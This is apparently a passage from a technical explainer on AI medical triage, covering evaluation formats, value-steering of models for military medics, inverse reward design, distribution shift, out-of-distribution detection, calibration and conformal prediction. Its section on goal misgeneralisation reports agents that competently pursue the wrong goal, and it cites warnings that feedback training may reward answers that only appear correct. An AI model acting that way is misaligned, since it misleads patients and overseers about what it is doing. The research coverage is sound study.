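The answer format may have caused some of the missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues required the tool to choose one of four levels, which most patients would never ask it to do. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) gave each of five models the same asthma case 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with a free written answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 forced answers and in all 25 free ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the forced answers and all of the free ones, while two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

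The title overstates this evidence. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health either, and across all 17 of their scenarios, patient-style messages with free answers raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. When they removed parts of the original study's instructions, some models improved and others got worse. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports that free answers were 17 percentage points more accurate than multiple choice for one small model, but 10 points less accurate for a larger model of the same family. Measurements inside the models showed that information about urgency was clearly present while they processed the patient's story, but weaker when they chose a letter.

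The reanalysis also restricted the format, accepting only "yes" or "no", yet several models caught nearly every emergency. This may be because the four-level scale offers a compromise, seeing a doctor within 48 hours, that the yes-or-no question does not. A model can hold the relevant information and still give the wrong advice, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the information. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 still gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of high-risk cases, and Grok 4.1 did so in 22%.

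Models give unreliable answers when asked what their priorities are. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost ratios that four model configurations reported with the ratios recovered from their decisions. The tasks were diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying, and the models could also decline to decide. The recovered costs predicted between 61% and 82% of a model's decisions. The reported costs predicted between 24% and 60%, and usually exaggerated the weight that the models gave to missed disease.

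In the same experiments, models that almost always declined to decide on some tasks became much more decisive when the prompt included a probability of disease, even if it was the model's own earlier estimate. The recovered costs also changed. A builder who adds a risk score to the prompt may therefore change the machine's priorities without meaning to, and should recover the cost ratio again afterwards.

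### Priorities on which experts differ

A single ratio can't express every priority. After an explosion, two medics may agree about each patient's chances and still disagree about whether to stay with a wounded soldier or search for others. The physicians split over the ValuePrism dilemmas in a similar way. DARPA set up its In the Moment programme for decisions like these, on the view that nobody should build one fixed set of values into a military system. The programme borrowed an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers check whether a computer's line falls within the spread of the experts' lines.

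To do the same for decisions, the programme measures decision attributes, which are tendencies in how a person decides. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's approach. Each participant answers a series of short scenarios, each posing a hard choice meant to bring out one attribute, such as how much the person prioritises the number of lives saved over the needs of the worst-injured patient. The result is a distribution rather than a single score, because people don't apply a priority equally in every situation. The team estimated that an accurate profile would need 30 to 50 scenarios per person. It used fewer and smoothed the results statistically, so the individual profiles are fairly rough.

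The next step is to steer a language model towards a profile. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) did this with instructions alone in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. For each attribute, one instruction describes a person who is high in it and another describes a person who is low in it. To imitate someone high in fairness, the system prompts the model five times with each instruction. An option's score is the number of times the model chooses it under the "high" instruction minus the number of times it does so under the "low" one. If the model chooses option A four times under "high" and once under "low", A scores 3 and option B scores −3, so the system chooses A.

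On 62 triage scenarios, the best model's choices matched the target about 50% of the time without steering. With steering, they matched 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones. One of the four models, Falcon-7B, hardly improved. The scenarios were also fairly easy to read, because their writers deliberately made the link between each option and its attribute obvious.

Later work allows finer targets than "high" or "low". In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), each attribute has a target value between 0 and 1. The language model scores every option on every attribute, and the system picks the option whose scores are closest to the target. Suppose the target for a medic's concern for personal safety is 0.3, and the options are to wait for an armed escort (0.9) or to go in now behind cover (0.2). The system would choose to go in. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in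 Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) applies Hu and colleagues' method outside medicine, matching choices of insurance plan to invented customers with different tolerance for risk.

Finally, the programme needs a score for how well the machine matches the person. Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. It is 0 for identical distributions and, on the usual scale, 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a medic favours patients from their own unit in 80% of scenarios, the divergence is about 0.03 when the machine does so in 60% and about 0.28 when it does so in 20%. But a low divergence doesn't guarantee agreement on particular patients. The medic might favour their own unit only when the injuries are similar, while the machine does so just as often but in different cases.

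### Whether medics trusted a machine that shared their priorities

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for 64 US military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes: how much each participant favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, patients from their own unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties over treating the current ones. They then showed each participant sets of decisions from an AI system that closely matched the participant's attributes, one that matched them poorly, and a baseline that had no target.

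Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time. Alignment seems to have a reliable but fairly small effect on trust, since a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. A small effect is consistent with the 85% result because a forced choice records which system someone prefers but not by how much, so a slight preference that most people share can produce a large majority.

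Participants' measured attributes were also related to what they did in a freer virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated patients. British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, the medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. This prevents their opinions about AI from affecting the result, but it also means the trials measure willingness to rely on a like-minded colleague. People might respond differently if they knew it was a machine.

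A more serious objection is that people can trust a system that is wrong. A medic with poor priorities will presumably prefer a machine that shares them, and none of these results measure patient outcomes. The programme responds that it deals only with decisions that have no agreed right answer, so the machine has no correct decision to abandon. That is reasonable when an attribute only breaks ties, as in Dstl's example of favouring one's own unit, where the patients' injuries are comparable.

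But attributes can also outweigh medical need. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that hits a thief and a person trying to stop him. The thief has the worse injuries. An unsteered language model treats the thief first, but when steered towards rewarding good conduct, it treats the other person first. Some doctors might sympathise with this choice, but it puts the patient with the greater medical need second.

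It is even harder to defend a machine that copies medics' tendency to favour their own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat the wounded. Hu and colleagues define favouring one's own group as a failure of fairness. If most medics in a panel had this tendency, a machine that matched them perfectly would copy it, as with the shared prejudice in De-Arteaga and colleagues' simulation.

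This is a reason not to copy every attribute, but the attributes are still worth measuring. A medical service that knows its staff tend to favour their own unit can use the same steering method to set that attribute to zero in the machine. It could still let individual medics choose between searching and staying, where both choices are defensible. Someone with authority over the service has to decide which attributes the service sets and which it leaves to individual medics, because trust ratings and alignment scores can't determine this.

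*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that people deciding whether to delegate to a system should weigh how closely it shares their values against how accurate its beliefs are and which actions it can take. A medic might do better with a system that reliably recognises internal bleeding but has slightly different priorities than with one that shares all the medic's priorities but often misses the bleeding.

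### Costs nobody stated

All these methods need someone to name the cost or attribute first. A proxy objective may work well in every situation its writer had in mind but give no guidance about something they didn't consider. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross terrain, whose designer thinks about dirt and grass but forgets that there might be lava.

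Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal, and loses 1 point for each tile of dirt it crosses and 2 for each tile of grass. The robot can detect lava, but the designer has left its value at 0. On a new map, the robot can take a long route over six tiles of dirt, which scores 4, or a short one over two tiles of dirt and two of lava, which scores 8. If it follows the written objective literally, it takes the short route and drives into the lava.

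Inverse reward design treats the written objective as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the maps they had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour on those maps:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ e^(β × V).

V is how well the resulting behaviour meets the true objective on the designer's maps, and β is how reliably the designer achieves this. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each of many possible true objectives is.

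The robot can learn a lot about dirt and grass from this. Suppose the designer's map had one route with four tiles of dirt and another with three of grass, and the written objective sends the robot over the dirt. If the written costs are the true ones, the dirt route costs 4 and the grass route costs 6. If the true costs are swapped, the dirt route costs 8 and the grass route costs 3. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the designer chose between an objective that leads over dirt and one that leads over grass. The designer would pick the dirt objective about 88% of the time in the first case and 0.7% of the time in the second. A robot that started with equal probabilities for the two cases would now assign a 99% probability to the written costs being right.

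It learns nothing about lava, because no route on the designer's map had any:

| Possible true value of a lava tile | Chance of writing this objective | Score of the lava route | Score of the dirt route |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | 88% | 208 | 4 |
| 0 | 88% | 8 | 4 |
| −100 | 88% | −192 | 4 |

Although the robot is now properly uncertain about lava, it may still enter it. If it considers the three values equally likely, the lava route has an average score of 8, so a robot that maximises the average will take that route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case among the objectives that remain plausible. The worst case is −192 for the lava route and 4 for the dirt route, so the robot takes the longer dirt route. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written objective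 literally. The method also helped when two sensor readings that had always agreed on the designer's maps disagreed on new ones. The triage machine faces the same problem when a man has a fever and a normal pulse.

The drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones. It would go just as far out of its way to avoid a paved road if the designer had not thought of roads. The result also depends on which objectives the robot starts with as possibilities, since a robot that never considered −100 would have crossed the lava. Finally, the method relies on the designer getting the familiar cases roughly right. If the designer had carelessly swapped the costs of dirt and grass, the robot would have become 99% sure that the swapped costs were correct.

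Triage often has no equivalent of the robot's long way round. Sending the chemical-leak patients home could be disastrous, but sending them into a crowded emergency department could expose staff and other patients to the chemical. When every option has a terrible worst case, planning for the worst helps little, and it makes more sense to ask someone. The off-switch game, a model by some of the same researchers, explains why a machine unsure of its objective can have reason to let a person overrule it.

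Even this caution depends on what the machine can detect. The robot could avoid lava because its sensors distinguished lava from dirt, although nobody had assigned lava a value. The triage system can't detect chemical exposure, so the exposure won't make it more cautious about the patients from the leak.

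## Recognising that a case is unfamiliar

Unlike exposure to the leaked chemical, many changes show up in the data that a triage system receives. A system that detected such a change could warn its users or pass the case to a person. How the change shows up depends on the kind of distribution shift.

### Three kinds of shift

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Triage example |
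|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift (or covariate shift) | The mix of patients | The chance that a patient with given signs has an emergency | A care home opens nearby, so more patients over 85 arrive |
| Prevalence shift (or label shift) | The share of patients who have an emergency | The signs that emergencies and other cases produce | An outbreak makes a known illness more common |
| Concept shift (or concept drift) | What a given set of signs means | Possibly the mix of patients | The hospital starts treating patients earlier, so fewer of those with the same signs get worse |

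An outbreak of dengue, a mosquito-borne infection, is a real example of prevalence shift. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) explains that an outbreak raises the share of patients with dengue but does not change its symptoms. A diagnostic model must therefore update its predictions for the same symptoms. The earlier-treatment example comes from *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a hospital monitoring system.

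Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, people with mild illness used hospitals less and admissions moved towards higher-risk patients. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that hospitals also had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert because it could not adapt to the new patients. A change in testing practice can also cause a shift. If nurses stop ordering a blood test for everyone and order it only for patients who look ill, a missing result starts to mean that the patient looked well. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) shows that such a change alters both the recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome, even if the patients are no different.

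### The same signs when emergencies are more common

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 10% chance of being an emergency. In its training records, 5% of patients were emergencies, but an outbreak has since raised the share to 30%. The easiest way to correct the estimate for this change is to use odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.

Before anyone looks at the patient's signs, a 5% share means odds of 1 to 19. The model's 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the signs multiplied the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. In a pure prevalence shift the signs are as informative as before, so they still multiply the odds by 19/9. The starting odds are now 3 to 7, and

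3/7 × 19/9 ≈ 0.905, which is a probability of 0.905/1.905, or 47.5%.

If missing a case is five times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the referral threshold is about 17%. A patient with the same signs should have stayed at home before the outbreak but should go to hospital now.

The hospital could instead keep the old scores and lower the threshold. An old score of 2.4% now corresponds to a true risk of about 17%, so 2.4% would be the new threshold. Adjusting the scores as well would count the outbreak twice. The hospital also has to reconsider how it measures performance. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists performance measurement, the probabilities and the decision rule as the stages where prevalence shift matters most.

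### Working out what has changed

The correction needs the new share of emergencies, which nobody may know yet. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate it from the model's own outputs. Suppose that on past records the model flagged 80% of emergencies and 10% of other patients. When 5% of patients were emergencies, it flagged 13.5% of all patients. This week it flagged 31%. If *q* is the new share of emergencies, then

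0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.31, so *q* = 0.30.

This works only if emergencies still look as they used to. If the extra flagged patients come from the new care home, the model may already be scoring them correctly, and raising everyone's score would be a mistake. The patient with a 10% score should go to hospital if there is an outbreak and stay at home if there is only a new care home, but the share of flagged patients could be 31% either way. Doctors would have to find out what was wrong with some of the flagged patients to tell the two apart.

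A faulty connection that drops heart-rate readings can change the data much as a change in the patients would. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) stress that detecting a shift doesn't show how it affects the model. They reproduce the observed change on older data with known answers, treating changes in the population separately from faults in the data. In their experiments, this separation generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

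A hospital that monitors only how well a model ranks patients might think the model is improving while its probabilities become less accurate. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on two years of visits to an Australian emergency department, then tested it on the next six years. Its ability to rank patients by their chance of admission rose slightly on average, from 0.860 to 0.875 (where 0.5 is guessing). But the typical gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual admission rates grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and its forecast of the beds needed each day went from almost exact to wrong by 7.4 beds on average. Retraining every three or six months reduced the bed error to between 4 and 4.5.

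### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

The methods described so far compare groups of patients, but a triage system also needs a way to check whether its answer about one patient is reliable. Researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection, and most detectors use the patient's distance from past cases, the model's confidence or disagreement between models.

The most direct approach is to measure how far a case is from the average one. Suppose temperature and heart rate usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. One patient is 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above average on both. The man on the beta-blocker is 1.5 above average on temperature but 0.5 below on heart rate. By ordinary distance, he is closer to the average than the first patient is (1.6 compared with 2.1). The Mahalanobis distance, which many detectors use, accounts for the correlation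 and puts him much further away (4.5 compared with 1.5). The detector flags the combination even though his temperature and pulse are each unremarkable for an emergency department.

However, detectors usually measure distance between features, which are the numbers a network computes from its inputs before it reaches an answer. If a network had learned the fever rule, its features might leave out heart rate, and the man would look like any other patient with a fever. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* by giving pictures of dogs to a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance (0.537). Restricting the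 distance to the most useful features improved results by over 10 percentage points on average in larger networks. But the useful features differed from one set of unfamiliar images to another, so a builder would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

A detector can instead flag cases on which the model has low confidence. This confuses doubt about which known category fits a case with doubt about whether any of them does. The model may have low confidence about a familiar kind of patient who fits two categories about equally well, and high confidence about an unfamiliar kind who closely resembles patients in a known category. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

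A network's confidence can even rise as a case becomes less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Far enough from the data, the network's scores change at a constant rate as a case moves further away, so the scores for different answers keep moving apart and the confidence in one answer approaches 100%.

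An invented model with a single input shows the effect. It computes a score *s* = 0.5 × (temperature − 38) and converts it into a probability of an emergency, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). At 40 °C the score is 1 and the probability is 73%. If a nurse enters a healthy patient's temperature in Fahrenheit, as 98.6, the score is 30.3 and the probability is more than 99.9999%. A simple range check would catch this error, but a check for strange combinations of a hundred inputs is much harder to write. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues still constructed noise images that produced high confidence.

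They reduced the problem by training networks to give low confidence on noise. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proved that its form of an extra "none of these" answer prevents extreme confidence far from the training data. Unfamiliar cases closer to the data are harder. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" category, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. For triage, such a category would work only for unfamiliar cases similar to those the builder had thought of.

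The remaining approach is to train several models and see whether they disagree. Results from D'Amour and colleagues (2020) suggest why this might work, although they were studying underspecification and did not test disagreement as a way to detect unfamiliar cases. They trained 50 image models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All scored close to 76% on ordinary test images, and two models typically disagreed on 16% of them. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two models typically disagreed on 51%.

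Their medical models behaved similarly. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also compared two versions of a model for predicting kidney injury that differed only in their random numbers. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, both versions changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

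Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that a case is familiar. The image models were right on only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs, but two models agreed on 49%, so a typical pair gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. If fever is much easier to learn than heart rate, fifty triage models could all learn the fever rule and agree about the man on the beta-blocker. More records may not help. Li and colleagues found that one method based on this kind of uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar cases as the amount of familiar data grew, because the added data left models less room to differ.

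Larger models help somewhat. Li and colleagues also tested one trained on images from across the internet. A detector that used this model's features, and was trained on examples of the unfamiliar images themselves, still ranked a familiar and an unfamiliar image in the wrong order more than 5% of the time.

### Odd cases that change nothing

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would not solve the triage problem. If the hospital buys thermometers that record an extra decimal place, the detector may flag every new patient, although no decision should change. It would also miss the patient with a 10% score during the outbreak, who looks ordinary but now needs a different decision.

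Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested how often detectors confuse harmless shifts in the data with harmful ones. They used models that make predictions from tables of data, and counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. In one dataset about income, the shift had raised accuracy by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 existing detectors flagged it essentially every time. Some of the detectors that looked best on harmful shifts did so because they flagged almost everything.

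One method briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original answers on a batch of new cases while still answering a set of known cases correctly. If the new cases resemble the known ones, these aims conflict and the error on the known cases stays high. If the new cases are different, the model can do both. The method therefore raises an alarm when the error on the known cases is unusually low compared with earlier runs on familiar batches.

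The better of the method's two versions caught at least 99% of harmful batches in six of seven datasets, and 71% in the other, which was about heart disease. In the seven datasets with harmless shifts, it correctly raised no alarm at least 92% of the time in four, but almost never in two others, one of which was about hospital readmission for diabetes. Nguyen and colleagues explain that some false alarms are unavoidable because accuracy falls only if more cases land where the model makes mistakes, and that can't be determined from inputs without correct answers. Their measure of harm counts a missed emergency and a needless referral as equally bad, so a shift they call harmless could still matter in triage. The method doesn't cover pure prevalence shift or concept shift.

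Looking at patients in batches can reveal an unusual event that would be missed by looking at them one at a time. Each person from the chemical leak may look like an ordinary asthma patient. But if 5% of patients normally arrive wheezing, independently of one another, the chance that 12 of the next 20 will be wheezing is less than one in a billion. A system that counted recent complaints could flag the leak even if it had no input for chemicals, although it might already have sent the first few patients home.

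### Limits on what a detector can learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether more data or a better method could, in principle, fix the remaining errors. Roughly, detection is learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as it trains on more familiar examples, whichever unfamiliar cases turn up. This is difficult because the method never trains on an unfamiliar case.

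The extended version of their work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no method can succeed in general if familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. For example, asthma patients and leak patients may have the same recorded signs. A detector that flags those signs as unfamiliar will wrongly flag the asthma patients, and one that accepts them will miss the leak patients. Which error is smaller depends on how many leak patients will come, which past records don't show.

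Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible even after the overlap is removed and even if a method may collect as many examples as it needs. Any finite set of records fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar cases, and unfamiliar cases could lie between the recorded ones.

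They also showed that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar patient differs from every familiar one by more than some fixed amount. A detector can then accept anyone within that distance of a recorded patient and flag everyone else. With enough records, it will accept nearly all familiar patients and never accept an unfamiliar one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data have convenient properties like this gap. Temperatures in Fahrenheit leave such a gap, but the first patients with a new strain of flu probably don't. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere, so a builder has to choose one for the surprises expected in a particular setting.

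### A competent machine with the wrong goal

These detectors look for strange inputs or signs of doubt, but a machine that takes a series of actions can fail while appearing fully confident. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with agents, programs that learn to act by receiving rewards. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

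In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. In triage, an agent that arranges beds might earn a reward whenever an urgent patient gets one quickly. If all the urgent patients in training came by ambulance, it might learn to find beds for ambulance arrivals. At a hospital where many urgent patients come by car, it would still find beds just as efficiently, but it would give them to ambulance arrivals instead of those patients.

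An agent can learn a wrong goal even if it matches the right one only imperfectly during training. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

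The cause is the same as with the two rules that agreed on every past patient, and examples that distinguish the goals help here too. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The levels already varied in many other ways, which hadn't helped, so someone had to realise that the coin's position mattered.

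*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that a training method can do part of this search by favouring situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Levels where the agent runs past a reachable coin therefore appear more often in training. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores instead can fail, because in some levels no agent could score well. The search still covers only situations that the training game can generate.

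*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training language-model agents on human feedback may reward answers that only appear correct. Developers can check each step of an agent's reasoning as well as the result, but the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics, where each step is right or wrong on its own. This evidence does not show that such checks can detect an agent that takes many sensible steps towards the wrong objective.

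### What is unfamiliar to a language model

When a model is trained on one hospital's records, a new case can be compared with those records. A language model is trained on a large share of all public text, and outsiders often can't search that text, so it is hard to say what would be new to the model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers then added one typo to a chosen share of the words, so they knew what was new to the model and how much of it there was. The experiment is well controlled, but a triage chatbot's training data would certainly have included typos.

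Other researchers search the training data directly. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) checks whether sequences of words in a model's output appear in its training text, using two families of models whose training data are public. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) searches by meaning, because a close paraphrase may not share any phrases with the original. Both papers study what models write, but a builder could run the same searches on what patients write. When the training data are secret, researchers have to infer what they contain. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, estimates that at least 90% of open models have no more than 5% overlap with its unusual images, and uses this estimate in its argument about closed models.

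None of these measures shows whether a difference matters to the decision. "I took two paracetamol" and "I took twenty paracetamol" are nearly identical as text, but the second message describes a dangerous overdose. A message full of unusual spelling may describe a common cold. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that performance can drop abruptly when the text moves to a different language or highly specialised jargon, so unusual language can still be worth detecting.

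A language model can also lack the fact that decides a case, even if its training data included everything published about the illness. A patient who describes a fever and aching joints may not know that dengue has spread through the town this week, and the model's training data ended before the outbreak. The hospital could add current local figures to the prompt, but it would then have to recover the model's cost ratio again, as it would after adding a risk score.

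## Measuring how confident the machine should be

A chatbot with no information about a dengue outbreak will do less harm if it gives its answer with low confidence, because the patient or a doctor then has a reason to check. This helps only if a machine's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

### Comparing confidence with results

Suppose a triage machine decides about ten patients and gives its confidence in each decision. Doctors later establish the right decision for all ten:

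| Patients | Stated confidence | Right decisions | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 90% | 5 | 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 |
| Five | 50% | 2 | 5 × 0.5² = 1.25 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct decisions in each group against the stated confidence, so a perfectly calibrated machine's points lie on the diagonal. The point for the 90% group is above the diagonal, at 100%, so the machine was underconfident about those patients. The point for the 50% group is below it, at 40%, so the machine was overconfident about that group.

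The expected calibration error is the average gap in the diagram, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and result over individual decisions, where the result is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Here it is (0.05 + 1.25)/10, or 0.13. Lower is better for both.

The two measures can rank machines differently. A machine that gives 70% confidence for all ten patients and is right about seven has a calibration error of 0, although its confidence doesn't help anyone find the three mistakes. Its Brier score is 0.21, which is worse than the first machine's 0.13. The calibration error also depends on the grouping. If the first machine's ten patients go into a single group, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, and its calibration error falls from 0.10 to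 0.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn about both of these weaknesses, but they think the bigger problem is that developers rarely publish any calibration figures. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A hospital therefore has to measure calibration itself, on far more than ten patients.

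Even a large sample can hide poor calibration on unfamiliar cases, which matter most here. Suppose a machine gives 90% confidence for each of 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. Overall, its calibration is perfect. But if 20 of the patients are unfamiliar cases and it is right about only 4 of those, its accuracy on them is 20%. The average is still 90% because the machine is right about 91% of the 980 familiar patients.

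### Noise in the world and lack of knowledge

Two patients with identical signs can have different illnesses. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise in the world and would remain however many records the machine had. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more records or facts could reduce it. The division between the two depends on the machine's inputs, since a blood test might settle a case that temperature and pulse leave at a 50% probability.

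A single confidence figure can't show whether a case is uncertain in itself or the machine hasn't learned how to judge it. Ten models trained on the same records might all put one patient's chance of an emergency at 50%. For another patient, five might give 5% and five might give 95%. The average is 50% for both patients, but the disagreement about the second shows that the models haven't learned which answer is right.

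A common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to measure uncertainty in bits, where a 50% chance counts as 1 bit and certainty as 0. A chance of 5% or 95% counts as 0.29 bits. For the first patient, each model has 1 bit of uncertainty and disagreement adds nothing. For the second, each model has 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 of the 1-bit total come from disagreement between the models. This method will underestimate the lack of knowledge if the models all share a mistake, such as the fever rule.

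Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that a language model should decline to answer when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and look for more information when it is epistemic. Looking for more information suits triage better than declining to answer. If a patient's chance of an emergency is 50% and nobody can learn more, a doctor faces the same odds as the machine, and the cost ratio already determines the decision.

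### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, rather than a single answer with a confidence figure. For example, a triage model might divide its probability among "emergency department", "doctor within 48 hours" and "stay at home", and the hospital might want the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

1. Take 99 patients whose right answers are known and whose records the model did not train on.
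2. Give each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible answer would have, and keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. Here, this means every answer with a probability of at least 20%.

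If the model gives a new patient 85%, 10% and 5%, the set contains only the emergency department. If it gives 45%, 40% and 15%, the set contains the emergency department and the doctor within 48 hours.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score with the 99 earlier ones. If nothing sets the new patient apart, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case it is no higher than the cut-off, and the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

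But the 90% is an average over all patients. If 5% of patients are emergencies, the sets could leave out the right answer for all of them and still reach 90% by including it for about 95% of everyone else. The hospital can prevent this by calculating the cut-off for "emergency department" from past emergencies alone, and it needs at least nine of them for a 90% target. It can't do the same for an unfamiliar kind of patient, because it has no past examples.

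The guarantee also assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every order of the 100 patients was equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If one new patient in five is of a kind for which the set never contains the right answer, the overall rate falls to 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, and the sets may look no different. A model that had learned the heart-rate rule might give the man on the beta-blocker a 95% probability of "stay at home". His set would contain only that answer, and a nurse could easily mistake this for a sign of safety.

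### Repairs for a changing population

One repair gives more weight to the earlier patients who resemble the current ones. Suppose a new care home raises the share of patients over 85 from 10% to 30%. Each earlier patient over 85 now counts 3 times (30/10), and everyone else counts 0.78 times (70/90). The cut-off becomes the score at which the running total of the weights, added from the lowest score up, reaches 90% of their sum. That sum includes the weight of the new patient, whose score is unknown and is treated as infinitely high. If the new patient's weight is more than a tenth of the sum, no earlier score is high enough to serve as the cut-off, and the set contains every possible answer.

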